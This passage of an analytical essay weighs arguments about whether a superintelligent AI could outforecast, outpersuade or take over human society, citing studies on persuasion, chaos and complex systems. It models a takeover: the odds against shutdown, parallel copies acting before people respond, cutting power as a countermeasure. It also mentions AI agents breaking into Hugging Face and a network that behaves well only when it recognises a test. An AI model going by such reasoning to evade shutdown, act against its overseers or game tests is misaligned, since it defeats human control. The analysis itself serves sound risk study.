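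They doubt that the fully automated firm would have much of an advantage. Better analysis improves predictions over short periods, but uncertainty grows over longer ones, until the best available forecast comes from a simple rule of thumb that people can use as well as any machine. Strategies like a queen sacrifice in chess, which pays off only because the player has an answer to every possible reply, would therefore be of little use in business or politics.

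As evidence they use the cognitive scores of Swedish men in their army entrance examinations.

| Occupation | Planning horizon, according to Barak and Edelman | Standard deviations above average | Earnings (thousand kronor a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | Long | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | Long | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | Long | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | Long | 0.6 | 1,046 |
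| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | Long | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | Shorter | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | Shorter | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | Shorter | 1.0 | 530 |

The people who plan furthest ahead tend to have lower intelligence scores, and many of them earn more. Barak and Edelman infer that intelligence matters less for long-range decisions. AI Impacts objects that if chief executives also need a trait like charisma, and employers have to trade it off against intelligence, the average executive will have a modest score even if intelligence is always useful.

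A simple model shows how strong this objection is. It assumes that suitability for running a large firm depends on many traits, that its correlation with intelligence is 0.25, and that firms choose the most suitable person in every thousand. The average chief executive then scores 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, almost exactly the figure for large Swedish firms. Each additional unit of intelligence improves suitability by the same amount in this model, so the Swedish scores can't show that returns diminish. But the model gives only limited support to the idea that a more intelligent AI would do better. An AI that was average in every other trait would have to be more than 13 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence to match the chosen executive, and nobody knows whether the linear relationship fitted to people holds that far out.

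The scores also fit the theory less well than they seem to. Chief executives of large firms score higher than those of small firms, even though they presumably plan for more people and further ahead. They also score almost the same as lawyers and judges.

AI Impacts also considers the conclusion unlikely. People are bad at many things that are predictable in principle, and even in a chaotic system a more intelligent agent may find better rules of thumb. The argument is a reason to think that the gap between people and a superintelligence is smaller than one might expect, but not that it is close to zero.

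A long-term goal also does not always require a long-range strategy, because an AI could pursue it through a series of hacking, engineering and marketing tasks, each with a result it can check. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in these fields within a few decades, but they argue that people with AI tools could also produce much more software with mathematical proofs of its security. That would help if the tools reliably do what the defenders want. Errors that would be a nuisance in office work could make the defenders lose a conflict with another AI.

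### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but far more power, because of technology, knowledge and institutions. An AI could therefore be very intelligent and still have little power, unless people gave it access to money, machines and networks. The cases of trading programs and ranked feeds support this, since their effects depended on access that people gave them.

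Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to be close to the limit of possible performance in some important tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Members of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios of rapid AI progress, replied the same year in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that they saw no good reason to think the limit lies so close to the best humans.

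The evidence on forecasting is still compatible with the prediction. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, a public tournament on current events, an AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth. This is impressive against experienced forecasters, but it does not beat the best people, let alone a team of them. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better read as a minimum for what they can do in 2026. A tournament that lasts a few months is also weak evidence about forecasts over many years, where Barak and Edelman expect the advantage to disappear.

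The evidence on persuasion is less favorable to the idea that people are near the limit. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor's exact prediction may still be right, because giving to charity costs the donor money but isn't clearly against the donor's interests. But AI systems could hardly have outperformed professionals by so much if the professionals had been close to the limit of persuasion in general.

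Barak and Edelman had been sceptical for another reason. They argued that an adult's far greater intelligence is not much help in getting a bone from a dog or a toy from a child. But a person can often get the bone by offering the dog something tastier, which another dog would not think of doing. The person only needs to know that dogs will often give up a bone for better food, and doesn't need to understand how this dog's brain works.

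The same distinction limits what we can conclude from chaos about manipulation. According to AI Impacts, chaos in networks of neurons typically makes exact prediction impossible within a second. A superintelligence therefore could not copy somebody's brain, try a thousand messages on the copy and pick the one that works. But canvassers only need to know which appeals work on average, and they can learn this from results.

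An AI that runs as many copies can learn such averages unusually fast. Suppose one appeal wins a donation from 3% of people and another from 3.3%. A canvasser would have to try each appeal about 54,000 times to tell reliably which works better, which would take almost six years at 50 conversations a day. A thousand copies of an AI working at the same pace would need about two days. The AI might end up with hundreds of small improvements and no theory of why any of them works, much like the students who improved the wheel.

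The ability to get a particular person to do something drastic may still have a low limit. AI Impacts suggests looking at the most effective brainwashing that people have achieved, and suspects that the limit is not far above it. Getting one specific guard to open a door is harder than getting any one of ten thousand employees to click on a link.

### Four differences between an AI and the people who changed ecosystems

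People who worry about superintelligence sometimes argue that, just as humans drove species extinct and changed the atmosphere without understanding ecosystems, an AI might have large effects on human society without understanding it. The two cases differ in at least four ways, though each difference has a counterargument.

#### People fight back

People can coordinate against an attacker in ways that moa could not against hunters. They can recognise an attack, work out who is behind it and change the rules. In Ashby's terms, a thinking opponent can produce a much greater variety of disturbances than a bird can, and the agent needs a response to each. People can also deliberately make themselves hard to predict, for example by choosing a guarded vehicle's route at random. If they can observe and correct faster than the agent, they may be able to cancel the effects of its plans even if they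 are less intelligent.

But living systems also adapt, as Australia's rabbits did to the myxoma virus. And people often respond slowly, as they did to the deaths of India's vultures and the failure of China's campaign against sparrows. A fast program dealing with a slow institution is like a controller that can act several times between its opponent's moves. Behaving unpredictably also doesn't protect people if the agent's action has the same result whatever they do, as with the reset lever on the dial.

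The balance probably depends on whether people notice the attack. They are much better at resisting an obvious opponent than at giving up something useful that is slowly making them dependent, which is the danger Fjelland describes.

#### An AI depends on what it might damage

The people who hunted the moa to extinction could live on other food. An AI needs electricity, data centres and replacement chips, which currently depend on the skilled work of many people. If it caused a general collapse, it would probably shut itself down too. An AI trying to survive would therefore need a fairly good model of the economy that supports it, so that it could avoid causing a collapse. People can also exploit this dependence by cutting off its power.

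But dependence on a system does not stop agents from damaging it. Newfoundland depended on cod, and both the fishing fleet and the government had good reason to preserve the stock, yet it collapsed. An AI that misjudged its own supply lines might destroy them, and people would suffer whether or not the AI survived. The AI's dependence could also shrink if people build automated factories and power stations for commercial reasons. Dependence therefore makes a deliberate attack less attractive in the near future, but it protects much less against mistakes.

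#### People had thousands of years to learn

Humans gained their power over nature through an immense amount of trial and error. Farmers, hunters and toolmakers kept what worked, and their mistakes were mostly local. A new AI would not have its own history of trial and error, and people would notice what it was doing before it could spend centuries building one.

An advanced AI would start with much of what people have written down, including accounts of their mistakes. It could also experiment in simulation and run many copies that share what they learn. How much this helps depends on the system. In software, an AI can see within seconds whether an attempt has worked, so its copies can make thousands of attempts in a day. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working in this kind of environment.

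If a lake takes ten years to respond to a treatment, a superintelligence must also wait ten years to see the result. A thousand copies could test a thousand treatments at once on a thousand lakes, but they would still wait ten years for the first results and ten more for the results of any treatment based on them. They could not run parallel tests on the world economy, because there is only one. Copies of the same program may also share a mistaken assumption, in which case the AI would learn little more from a thousand attempts than from one. Speed and the ability to run many copies therefore give an AI the greatest advantage in computer networks and in conversations with large numbers of people, and the least in ecology and national politics.

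#### A takeover is steering

The extinctions and the ozone hole were disturbances. An agent that takes over has to bring the world to a particular state, in which it is in control and nobody can remove it. Then it has to regulate the world, keeping it in that state despite opponents and accidents. The historical cases are not evidence that a shallow model is enough to reach that state or to maintain it.

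An AI could cause a catastrophe without taking over. A disturbance that killed billions of people would be just as bad if nobody had planned it. The analogy with ecosystems is fairly good for this kind of danger, provided that the AI has enough power to act on a large scale.

Another answer is that the target may be broad. Taking over does not require choosing everybody's future in detail, and many different worlds might satisfy an agent that wants only to be left alone with a large supply of computers. Suppose again that each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a large effect, which is equally likely to be any of 20 kinds. The agent needs 2,000 attempts on average to get one particular kind, but only 200 if any of ten kinds will do. The smallpox campaign did steer the world with a shallow model, but governments and most of the people it visited cooperated, and its opponent was a virus that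 could not plan.

Failed attempts could also get the AI shut down. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of getting the AI shut down for good, and otherwise changes nothing. The AI then has about a 17% chance of succeeding before people stop it, however long it continues. Working faster does not improve these odds, because it also brings the shutdown closer. The odds do improve if many copies can act before anyone responds. If a hundred copies each make an independent attempt at the same moment, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, although copies that share the same weaknesses would do worse. The AI's chance of success therefore depends heavily on how quickly people would detect a failed attempt and whether they could then stop all the copies.

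An AI that had to govern the world afterwards would probably need a much deeper model. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorem that agents competent at many long goals contain a world model. If part of the world is too hard to model accurately, no agent, whatever its internal design, can be reliably competent at a wide range of long goals there. This is the best-supported version of the sceptics' second premise because it has a proof. But it applies to agents that are reliable across many goals, and an AI that has one goal and can tolerate failures does not need that reliability.

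### Developers also work with partial models

If complex systems are hard to model, that is also a problem for the people who build AI. Steinhardt (2023) argues in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems and economies. The methods engineers use to make bridges and ordinary machines safe may therefore fail for neural networks.

Developers mostly control a network by feedback. They score its behaviour, adjust its internal numbers to raise the score and repeat this many times, usually without knowing what the numbers represent. As with the smallpox teams, this can work well without a deep model, as long as developers can see the results and reverse mistakes. It works badly if the score is misleading. A network that behaves well only when it recognises a test would keep its high score while the problem got worse, as happened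 with the cod catches.

Landgrebe and Smith would reject the comparison with ecosystems. In their view, every AI system is a set of mathematical models that a computer runs deterministically, so it has none of the complexity of a living thing. But a system that follows exact rules can still be very hard to predict, as the chaotic logistic map is.
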